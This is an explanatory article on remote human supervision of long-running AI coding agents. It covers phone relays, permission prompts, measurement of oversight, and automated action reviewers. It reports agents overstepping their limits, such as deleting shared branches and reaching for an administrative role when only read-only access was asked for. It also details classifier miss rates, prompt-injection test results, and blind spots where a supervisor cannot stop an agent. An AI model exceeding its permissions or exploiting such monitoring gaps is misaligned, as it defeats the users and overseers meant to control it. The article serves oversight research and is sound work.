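# Human supervision of long-running AI agents through remote monitoring

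## How a person supervises an agent from another device

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. A long-running agent works for many minutes, hours or days between instructions from a person. Someone remains responsible for it during that time but is often away from the machine. Remote supervision means watching an agent, approving its actions, redirecting it or stopping it from a device other than the one it runs on, at present mostly through a phone or a browser.

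Four makers of coding agents brought this kind of access to phones in the first half of 2026. Anthropic announced Remote Control for its agent, Claude Code, on 24 February (*Claude Code Remote Control keeps your agent local*). OpenAI put its agent, Codex, into the ChatGPT app on 14 May. Four days later, the code-hosting company GitHub made remote control generally available for Copilot CLI, its agent for the terminal (the text window in which programmers type commands). Cursor, a code editor built around agents, released an iPhone and iPad app as a public beta on 29 June (Collab365, *Cursor ships iOS app for controlling its AI coding agents*, 2026). Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported at the end of November that Cursor had become Grok Build, but the app's documentation uses the old name.

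People disagree about how useful remote access is. Some want a person to be able to reach the agent at all times. Others would rather pass routine approvals to an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks the agent's actions. Some think that supervising agents wears the supervisor down, whatever the device.

### What the agent does between instructions

A program that developers call a harness runs the model in a loop. It first sends the model the person's instruction, and the model replies with a next step, such as reading a file or running a test. The harness carries out the step, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back to the model. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or proposes something that needs a person's consent. The record of stated reasoning, actions and results is called the trace, and it contains most of the information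 available to a supervisor.

OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) gives two examples. In one, a developer waiting for coffee asks Codex to look into a bug. Codex inspects the relevant files, reproduces the bug in a browser, runs tests and starts on a fix. The developer answers from their phone if it needs clarification or permission. In the other, Codex is partway through a refactor (a reorganisation of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged) when it finds two workable approaches. It stops, and the developer picks one during their commute. Both examples come from a product announcement, and in both the agent asks at the right moment. They don't cover an agent that makes a mistake without detecting it and so has no reason to ask.

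An agent's loop and its tools can run in different places. With Copilot CLI and Claude Code Remote Control, the loop and tools both run on the user's computer, though the model runs on a company's servers. In a cloud session, the loop and tools both run on a rented machine. Cursor has a cloud option too, but its Remote Control moves only the loop to Cursor's cloud, while terminal commands, file edits and tests still run on the user's computer. These arrangements look similar on a phone but behave differently when something disconnects.

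### One session, from the laptop to the phone

A developer who wants to leave the desk while Copilot CLI is working on a laptop can type `/remote on` to turn on remote control. The command displays a link, along with a QR code that opens the session in GitHub's phone app. Remote control is off by default, and in a company an administrator has to allow it first. Without it, the developer can still read the session, because GitHub copies sessions to the user's account anyway, but can't steer the agent.

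From then on the laptop streams session events (messages, tool use and permission requests) to GitHub's servers, and the phone displays the session from there. According to GitHub, the phone sends its commands to the same servers, and Copilot CLI keeps checking for new ones and feeds them into the local session. These servers are the relay. Claude Code and Codex also use relays, which spare the user from opening the laptop to connections from the internet, but every approval and every order to stop has to pass through a third machine.

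GitHub (2026) describes lock-screen notifications that let a developer follow an agent from a phone. Each notification shows one of four states: in progress, waiting for user input, idle or finished. Tapping it opens the session's log. The states indicate whether the agent is busy, but not whether the work is going well. To judge that, the developer has to read the session view, which GitHub says covers the plans Copilot is researching, the files it reads, the changes it makes and the commands it runs.

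If the notification reads "waiting for user input", Copilot has reached an action that requires consent and has issued a permission prompt, a request for a person to allow or deny one action before the agent takes it. Copilot's prompts concern the use of a tool, a file path or a web address. The developer can respond remotely, but the terminal at home still accepts input, so a colleague there could answer the same prompt. Copilot uses whichever response arrives first.

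The developer can also message the agent without waiting for it to ask. GitHub's *Remote control for Copilot CLI sessions now generally available* distinguishes steering the agent while it works from queuing a message for when the current step finishes. In plan mode, the agent proposes a plan before starting, which the developer can approve or reject from the phone. The developer can also use a command to cancel whatever the agent is doing. When the work is done, the developer can remotely open a pull request (a proposed set of changes that others can inspect before it joins the main code), review it and merge it.

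A person can't turn off the permission prompts from the phone, because `/allow-all` and Copilot's other slash commands don't work in the remote interface.

### What Claude Code and Cursor do differently

Claude Code Remote Control follows the same design, in which the agent works on the user's machine and Anthropic hosts the relay. Willison (2026) tried it the day after the announcement and, in *Claude Code Remote Control*, called it "a little bit janky". He had to log out and back in to get past an error, and he could run only one session per machine. Anthropic now documents a server mode that supports several sessions at once.

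A phone connected to Claude Code shows the conversation as it appears in the terminal, plus any subagents (helper agents that the main one has started) already running in the background. The supervisor can stop one subagent without stopping the rest. There is also a pane for the diff, the line-by-line comparison of old and new code. On a separate branch with its own commits, the pane shows everything that has changed since the branch split off. On the default branch, it shows only uncommitted changes, so edits the agent has already committed there are missing, and an empty pane does not mean that nothing has changed. If someone at the terminal switches to another conversation, the phone receives the new messages but none of the earlier history.

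How often Claude Code asks for permission depends on its permission mode. For a session on the user's own computer, the app offers Manual, Accept edits, Plan and Auto. Cloud sessions have all of these except Manual, so the user can't choose to approve every edit. Bypass permissions, which removes permission checks altogether, can't be selected from the app for either kind of session. Neither Anthropic nor GitHub, then, lets users turn on the most permissive setting remotely. This may be a deliberate safeguard or an unfinished feature (GitHub describes the commands as "not currently available").

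Two settings control push notifications. One allows a notification when the model judges that something is worth reporting, and the other covers permission prompts and questions. The user can also ask in the instruction to be notified of a specific event, such as the tests finishing. A permission prompt stays open until someone answers it.

Cursor's app emphasizes reviewing finished work. The supervisor can watch the stream, send follow-up instructions and open a subagent's transcript, but the longest part of the feature list covers pull requests. The supervisor can read full diffs, see the results of automated checks, add reviewers and merge. Cloud agents also produce demos, screenshots and logs of their work. *Build from anywhere with Cursor for iOS*, by Brauchli, Mukherjee and Niparko, describes these as an easy way to validate the work. The app sends notifications when an agent finishes,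 needs input or is ready for review, and the lock screen can track eight agents at once.

Cursor's app has no editor, terminal or file browser, and Cursor says it is for directing and reviewing. A supervisor who doubts a test result on the phone can't rerun the test by hand. They can only ask the agent to rerun it or wait until they are at a desk. Much of the evidence for the agent's work therefore comes from the agent itself. This is fine if the agent is merely slow or clumsy, but it is more of a problem when the supervisor needs to know whether the agent's account is accurate.

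### When the connection drops

If the phone loses its signal, the agent keeps working. Cursor's chat stream pauses while the app is in the background and catches up when the person returns. The app also opens with data already on the phone before fetching anything new, so on a poor connection the supervisor may be looking at outdated information about the agent's work.

If the laptop goes to sleep, remote access stops. Copilot's remote control is unavailable until the machine is back online, while Claude Code reconnects automatically once the machine wakes. OpenAI's *Remote connections* says Codex also loses access and recommends a dedicated, always-on computer for longer work. In Cursor's split arrangement, the loop keeps running in the cloud but can do little because its tool calls need the sleeping computer. All four makers offer some way to keep the machine awake. Copilot's `/keep-alive`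 command has a `busy` setting that lets the laptop sleep when a task is finished but keeps it awake while the agent is waiting for an answer, when an absent supervisor most needs to reach it. Cloud agents continue with the laptop closed.

The awkward case is when the laptop is awake and only its link to the relay has broken. An interactive Claude Code session stays usable at the keyboard and keeps retrying for as long as a network outage lasts. In server mode, the program stops retrying and exits after roughly ten minutes. The person in the browser sees a message such as "Remote Control disconnected", but Anthropic warns that this message doesn't show whether Claude, or a subagent, is still working. The only way to find out is to go to the computer. If the laptop has no network at all, the agent will stall before long because it can't reach the model. If only the relay link has failed, the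 agent may keep working, and the supervisor can neither see what it is doing nor stop it from the browser, because both depend on that link.

### The four jobs of a supervisor

The session on the train involved several kinds of work that are worth separating, because evidence about one often doesn't apply to another.

Watching means reading the agent's trace while it works. The agent does not wait or slow down for the supervisor to do this. Each time the supervisor looks at the trace is called a check-in. Between check-ins, the supervisor learns about the agent's work only from notifications.

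A person approves single actions by answering permission prompts. The agent pauses that part of its work until the person responds. The decision is usually quick because the person only has to allow or refuse one command. But an action can look harmless on its own, and the person may be able to judge it only by knowing the longer sequence it belongs to. For example, deleting a folder is routine if the agent created it an hour ago.

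Each decision covers more of the work when a person reviews plans and results. The person approves or rejects a plan before the work begins, and later judges results such as the diff, the test output or the finished document. Answering a question, as in OpenAI's example of choosing between two approaches, is a similar kind of decision because it sets the direction for everything that follows. These decisions require more reading than a permission prompt and more knowledge of the task's purpose.

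A supervisor intervenes by stopping, correcting or redirecting a running agent. When an agent needs permission, the software prompts the supervisor and shows where to answer, but the supervisor has to start an intervention unprompted. To do that, the supervisor has to be watching, notice a problem, decide that it is serious enough to interrupt the agent, and get the message through in time.

The settings shift the supervisor's work from one task to another. Under auto-approve, the agent acts without asking about each action, so the supervisor has to catch errors by watching the agent and reviewing its results instead of by answering permission prompts.

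### The user and the company

The remote view is private to the person who started the agent. GitHub allows remote control only from the account that began the session, and Cursor ties each session to one account and one machine. A manager therefore can't open an employee's session on a phone and deny a command.

Companies with many agents have a different set of tools. GitHub brought its version out of preview in February, as announced in *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026). The owner of an enterprise account can list all agent sessions from the last 24 hours and follow the agents' activity in an audit log, which administrators can stream elsewhere for long-term storage and analysis. Since the update described in GitHub's *Discover and manage agent activity with new session filters* (2026), administrators can also sort sessions by repository, status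 and the user who started them. The status "idle waiting for user" lets them find every agent in the company that has stopped because its supervisor hasn't answered.

An administrator may supervise several hundred sessions as a group. They can see which ones failed, timed out or ran in a sensitive repository, and can change the rules for all of them, including whether staff may use remote control at all. The developer on the train sees one session closely and knows what it was meant to achieve. Studies of whether a person can catch an agent's mistake mostly apply to the developer, but the question of how many agents one person can handle applies to both.

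### How to measure supervision

Catch rate is the share of harmful or mistaken actions that a reviewer notices and blocks. A reviewer can get a perfect catch rate by denying every action, so the measure also needs a figure for false alarms, which are harmless actions the reviewer blocks by mistake.

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a day and 10 of them are harmful. A reviewer who blocks 8 of the 10 has a catch rate of 80%. If the same reviewer also blocks 49 of the 490 harmless actions, the false-alarm rate is 10%. The reviewer has then blocked 57 actions, and only 8 of them, about one in seven, were harmful. When harmful actions are rare, most of the actions that even a fairly careful reviewer blocks will be harmless, whether the reviewer is a human or an automated system.

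Two further measures are detection delay, the time from the agent's error to when someone notices it, and response time, the time from the agent's request to the person's answer. A supervisor who answers requests quickly can still be slow to notice errors. If an agent on auto-approve overwrites the wrong file at 14:00 and the supervisor notices at 14:50, the detection delay is 50 minutes, during which the agent may have built further work on the mistake. If the agent asks permission at 15:00 and the person answers at 15:12, the response time is 12 minutes, during which the agent usually sits idle.

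Workload is the attention and effort that supervising demands of a person. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire after the task, or by how much the person's performance on a second task drops. Counting prompts or minutes is simpler but misses much of the workload, because ten easy approvals may take less effort than one confusing diff.

### Three ideas from human-factors research

Human-factors research, the study of people working with machines, examined how people supervise automation in radar rooms, cockpits and control rooms long before AI agents existed.

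Vigilance decline is the drop in a person's ability to notice rare signals the longer they watch. It appears in tasks that look undemanding, where almost nothing happens but the observer must stay ready. Approval fatigue is a similar decline in attention, caused by answering many permission prompts rather than by a lack of events.

Situation awareness is knowing what a system is doing, why, and what it is likely to do next. A supervisor can have only part of it. Someone who reads on a lock screen that an agent is running tests knows what it is doing, but may not know why it chose those tests or what it will do if they fail.

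People lose track of a process they no longer perform themselves, which researchers call being out of the loop. Someone who only oversees the work doesn't pick up its current state along the way, so they have to reconstruct it, often when something has gone wrong and time is short. For example, a developer who hasn't touched a module since an agent took it over in the morning may get a permission prompt in the afternoon, understand the command, and still not know whether running it is a good idea. Skills can also fade, though over months rather than hours.

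## The case for being able to reach the agent at any time

People who take this view think a supervisor has to be able to step in when it matters, but doesn't have to approve every action. A supervisor who is away from the desk can step in only if they can reach the agent from wherever they are.

An agent now carries out many steps on a single instruction. Most of them are harmless, and a person who approved each one would lose much of the time the agent saves. The agent still needs a person at a few points, such as when it faces a choice it can't settle or has misunderstood the task and is about to base an afternoon's work on the mistake. Nobody can schedule these points, so without remote access, a developer with an hour-long meeting has to leave the agent either unsupervised or idle.

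GitHub promotes its remote control by telling developers that stepping away from the laptop used to mean losing sight of every running session. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". It advises against requiring people to approve every action, on the grounds that this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Both companies sell agents and benefit when customers leave them running for longer.

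Denicola (2026), in *My Agentic Coding Setup, July 2026*, describes using his phone on a train to have agents fix production bugs. He can reach the agents whenever he likes, but he turned approvals off completely so that he could step away from the computer. He runs the agents on a disposable virtual machine to limit the damage they can do.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic published its study on 18 February 2026, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers analysed millions of interactions from two sources. In Claude Code, they could follow whole sessions. The public API, which other companies use to build on Anthropic's models, covered a wider range of agents but showed only isolated tool calls. The researchers sampled 998,481 of these calls. Privacy rules kept them from reading the underlying data, so Claude did most of the classifying.

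Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in one turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat after mid-January. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, along with better models.

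Most turns end before anyone could leave the room. Remote access matters for the rare long turn and for any turn that ends with a question while the person is out. Long turns take up a disproportionate share of the day, since one 45-minute turn lasts as long as sixty median turns.

The researchers also found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's interpretation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. These findings are the main empirical support for the view because they suggest that people keep supervising after they stop approving each action.

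Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The rise in interruptions is compatible with this fall because it was measured per turn across users with different amounts of experience, rather than per session at one company over time.

Fewer interventions per session can still mean more interventions per day. A person who went from two sessions a day at the August rate to six at the December rate would intervene about 20 times a day, up from about 11. Anthropic's staff have since delegated far more. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their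 agents wrote. Being able to reach an agent at any time is less useful to someone who has no attention to spare.

In the API data, Anthropic classed only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If nearly all the others can be undone, a supervisor who arrives a few minutes late can often still help repair a mistake. A phone helps with irreversible actions only if the agent asks first or the supervisor happens to be watching.

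### Why agents stop and why people interrupt

From samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions, the researchers had Claude group the most common reasons on each side.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
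| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

A person could answer many of these questions from a phone. Choices between approaches, vague requests and approvals make up 59% of the stops. Test results and credentials account for another third, and the person may need to be at the computer for some of those.

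The questions are mostly about what the person wants, and surveys of developers suggest that their reasons for intervening are too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way. Other reasons were a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond the request (51%). Only 34% said they had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command.

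Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). If people contribute mainly by setting the direction, they should be available when the direction is in question, but they don't need to be there for every command.

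But a person who answers an agent's question may have little influence on the decision. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts each worked with a coding agent on a statistical analysis. Four analytical decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

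Neither option was wrong, so the analysts didn't make errors by agreeing, and the trial didn't involve phones. Still, a choice between approaches is the most common reason Claude Code stops. The analysts were specialists working on the analysis themselves, and a developer who sees two options and a recommendation on a small screen, with less context, seems unlikely to be more independent than they were.

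### What waiting costs

Developers can reduce the time an agent sits idle if they can answer its questions while away from their desks. Suppose an agent asks six questions in a day and can't continue until each one is answered. If each question waits 20 minutes for the developer to return to their desk, the agent sits idle for two hours. If the developer answers each one by phone in two minutes, it sits idle for 12 minutes.

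It has also interrupted the developer six times, perhaps in the evening. If the developer needs five minutes after each interruption to get back into the other work, that adds 30 minutes to the 12 spent answering. This is still worthwhile if the project is waiting for the agent, but not if nobody needs the result until tomorrow.

The two hours also depend on a single agent asking the questions one after another. If six agents each stop with one question at about the same time, their combined idle time is still two hours, but each project is only 20 minutes late, and the developer can answer all six questions in one sitting. Remote access therefore saves the most time on a long chain of dependent steps.

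*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) compares five widely used coding agents and finds nothing in their makers' public documents to show that any of them meaningfully accounts for how much an interruption disrupts the user. An agent that could estimate this disruption might save up two small questions and ask them together, which many users would probably welcome. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

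Letting the agent continue without an answer also cuts the waiting. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, describes a release of 1 July that gave users 60 seconds to answer a question before the agent could carry on without them, and calls this a misfeature. Under that rule, the developer in the example would have missed all six decisions even with the phone in hand, because each answer took two minutes.

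### Figures from later in 2026

Anthropic's numbers are from early 2026, when Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Both users and Anthropic have since moved away from that setting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions in June began with permission checks bypassed. In August the company made an automated reviewer the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The rise in auto-approve from 20% to over 40% therefore reflects people who chose to drop the prompts, whereas many new users today never see most of them.

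The best independent data come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford paper covering almost 18,000 sessions recorded between January and September. The sessions came from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Jellyfish, a software-analytics company, found a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes among its customers in spring 2026, but its figure includes idle time. Its *AI Agent Autonomy* describes an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. These populations and definitions differ too much to show a trend, but very long turns are rare in each population.

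Baumann and colleagues contradict Anthropic on whether Claude Code asks questions more often than people interrupt it. In Anthropic's February study, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the Stanford data, it asked in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. These rates stayed fairly stable throughout the period, so a change in the product probably doesn't explain the gap. The Stanford developers are a self-selected group, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. The two teams may also have counted questions differently. If the Stanford team counted only uses of Claude Code's dedicated question tool, they would have missed questions written as ordinary text at the end of a reply.

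The disagreement matters because remote access works best when the agent asks for help. If agents rarely ask, oversight depends more on the supervisor opening the session at the right time.

Most corrections in the Stanford data came after the agent had stopped. In roughly 46% of prompts, users pushed back by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure, about ten times as often as they interrupted it mid-turn. The figure is approximate because a language model labelled the prompts, and it agreed with human labels on whether a prompt was pushback in 79% of test cases. With a phone, a developer can make these corrections sooner, for example by reading the result on the train and sending the agent back to work before reaching the office. But the developer could do this without watching the agent run, because the work under review is already finished.

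### Whether more interruptions mean better oversight

Anthropic's researchers wrote that experienced users' interruptions indicate "some form of active monitoring", which is one possible explanation. But two developers could each interrupt nine turns in a hundred, even if one reads along and stops the agent within a minute of a mistake while the other comes back and stops it 30 minutes after one. To measure this detection delay, a researcher would need to know when each error happened, and Anthropic didn't report that.

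Many interruptions aren't corrections. Missing context and corrections together account for 32% of them. In another 14%, the person already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, which doesn't mean the agent had done anything wrong. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which would need more human input no matter how closely anyone was watching.

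Other interruptions come just after the agent presents something to judge. Baumann and colleagues looked at the agent's last tool call before each interruption. In 14.7% of cases it was the call that ends planning and starts the work, so the user had a finished plan to read. This call makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Such interruptions are useful oversight, but they depend on the agent presenting a plan and don't show that the person was watching beforehand.

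The rise in auto-approval and interruptions with experience may also partly reflect who keeps using Claude Code heavily, rather than how a typical user changes. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been different from the start.

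Wu and colleagues looked for a similar trade-off in a survey of developers and didn't find one, which may be a reason to doubt that experienced users replace approvals with closer watching. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. The survey didn't test whether these developers interrupted their agents more, so they could have been compensating in that way.

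Anthropic's data also don't directly measure supervision by phone. The company announced Remote Control six days after publishing the study, and the researchers didn't separate people at their desks from people supervising from elsewhere. Someone at a desk can keep the agent's window open beside their other work and notice trouble in passing, while someone using a phone has to decide to look.

The study also didn't measure whether the interventions were right. Stopping an agent that was doing well adds as much to the interruption rate as preventing a disaster. The closest evidence is in Anthropic's later report on expertise, which looked separately at sessions that had run into trouble, such as errors or failed tests. Of these, sessions led by novices ended in verified success 4% of the time, compared with 15% for experts, after adjusting for the type and value of the task. This suggests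 that it matters who steps in, but the evidence is weak because the classifier judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user.

None of the studies above directly tested whether being able to reach the agent at any time improves supervision. Such a test would give two groups of supervisors the same long tasks and let only one group reach the agent by phone. It would then measure how many errors each group stopped, how often each interrupted good work by mistake, and how long errors went unnoticed.

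## The case for handing routine approvals to an automated reviewer

An agent that asks before each action can send one person hundreds of permission prompts a day. Supporters of automated review believe people stop reading the prompts long before the last one. They want a model to judge individual actions so that people can focus on plans and finished work.

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, says that action-by-action supervision fails through approval fatigue, because after a while "all approvals feel the same". Osmani also warns of "permission laundering", where people tired of prompts give the agent far more access than it needs. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, adds that checking every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel.

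A developer who hands routine approvals to an automated reviewer can still supervise from a phone. The agent would notify them when a plan is ready, when the work is finished or when the reviewer keeps blocking something, but not about each command.

### How carefully people read permission prompts

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of permission prompts in March 2026. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. A rate this high could mean that users had stopped reading the prompts, or that they were reading carefully and the agent rarely did anything wrong. If one prompt in a hundred deserves a refusal, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will approve 99%.

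Developers differ in how carefully they say they review permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission prompts. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people were describing their own diligence. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

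The same survey suggests that people examine some requests more closely than others, so someone who approves routine file reads with little thought may still check a deletion. About three quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests.

Many users get rid of the prompts instead. Anthropic found that by June, half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. Trębacz, Arnesen et al. (2026) found that a sizable minority of their colleagues at OpenAI let Codex run, without approval, any command beginning with "python" (*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Python can start other programs, so this rule removes most of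 the protection the prompts provide.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user's settings had approved the action automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some cases fall into both groups. Because all the reports involve harm, they can't show how often automatic approval leads to it, but they suggest that turning off the prompts is a bigger problem than misreading them.

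Supporters of automated review compare it with how people handle approval prompts now, which includes approving them without reading and switching them off. Automated review looks much less attractive when compared with a person who reads every prompt.

### What auto mode does with an action

Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, in March. It became a default in August, and Anthropic has since extended that default to interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

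In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and tried to delete them.

In auto mode, Claude Code first checks such a command against the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule usually brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for running tests, lets it through. Claude Code ignores very broad allow rules in this mode because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. If no rule applies, file reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review, except for some protected files. Nearly everything else, including the deletion of the branches, goes to the classifier, the model that does the reviewing.

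According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code sends an action to the classifier, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also leaves out the results of the agent's tools, because a file or web page may contain instructions that an attacker has planted to redirect the agent (prompt injection).

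This selection was based partly on testing. A version that also received the explanations and results was worse at catching agents that overstepped. Another version, which received only the tool calls, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. But with the chosen design, if the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

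In the March design, the classifier works in two stages. A quick first pass answers only yes or no and blocks when in doubt. It blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. Whatever it blocks goes to a second pass, which receives the same information but reasons before deciding. The second pass cut the false alarms to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

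In the earlier example of 500 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, a classifier with these rates would block about eight of the harmful actions and about two of the 490 harmless ones. The reviewer in that example blocked 49 harmless actions to catch the same number of harmful ones. But the 17% miss rate is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 10% and 30%.

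In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action, for example because the user had said something general like "clean up the PR" (a pull request). The current rules block a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, unless the user both permits it and names the branch. They would also block the deletion in the incident log, because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

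By default, the classifier also blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to a live production system, sending sensitive data to outsiders and merging a pull request that no person has approved. In one case at Anthropic, an agent that had been asked to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode stopped it.

Users can add limits by stating them in the conversation. If a developer writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the developer lifts the restriction. But the classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation at each check, so a limit is lost if its message is removed when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. This is most likely to happen with agents that run for hours, so a deny rule is a better choice for a developer who is leaving an agent unattended.

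When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Users can't change these thresholds.

Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, which fits less well with the argument for using it. If people are supposed to set the direction while a model checks the commands, those questions are among the interruptions worth keeping.

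### How Auto-review differs

In OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, the agent works without review inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer is also a Codex agent and judges only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mainly requests to go beyond the sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three. Most actions needed no approval because they stayed inside the sandbox, but that share depends on the project. An agent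 that constantly needs the network will produce many more requests.

Auto-review receives more information than Claude Code's classifier. It gets the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can look things up without changing anything, so it can check where a job number came from. But this access also exposes it to the agent's own account of events and to text from outside sources, both of which Anthropic chose to withhold from its classifier.

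After repeated denials, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission, whereas Codex ends the agent's current turn. Codex does this after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A Codex user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two reviewers on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is weak evidence about which reviewer is better, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks without one. Only 0.09% succeeded against them with permission checks switched off. Without restrictions, 19.03% succeeded against Codex, which suggests that its safeguards stopped about two thirds of the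 attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew the work only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

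The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked six that auto mode had allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
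| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the person and auto mode, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. That is only six more than auto mode alone caught, and adding the person would have brought back every prompt that auto mode was supposed to remove. Those six were about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. People would have caught about 16 of them if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. The commands that auto mode missed therefore seem to have been harder for people too, although Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and the 116 misses could come from a handful that many testers saw.

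The total of 943 is also based on the assumption that people would have behaved the same way with a classifier. They might have read even less carefully knowing that a model was also checking, or more carefully if the classifier had passed them only the doubtful cases.

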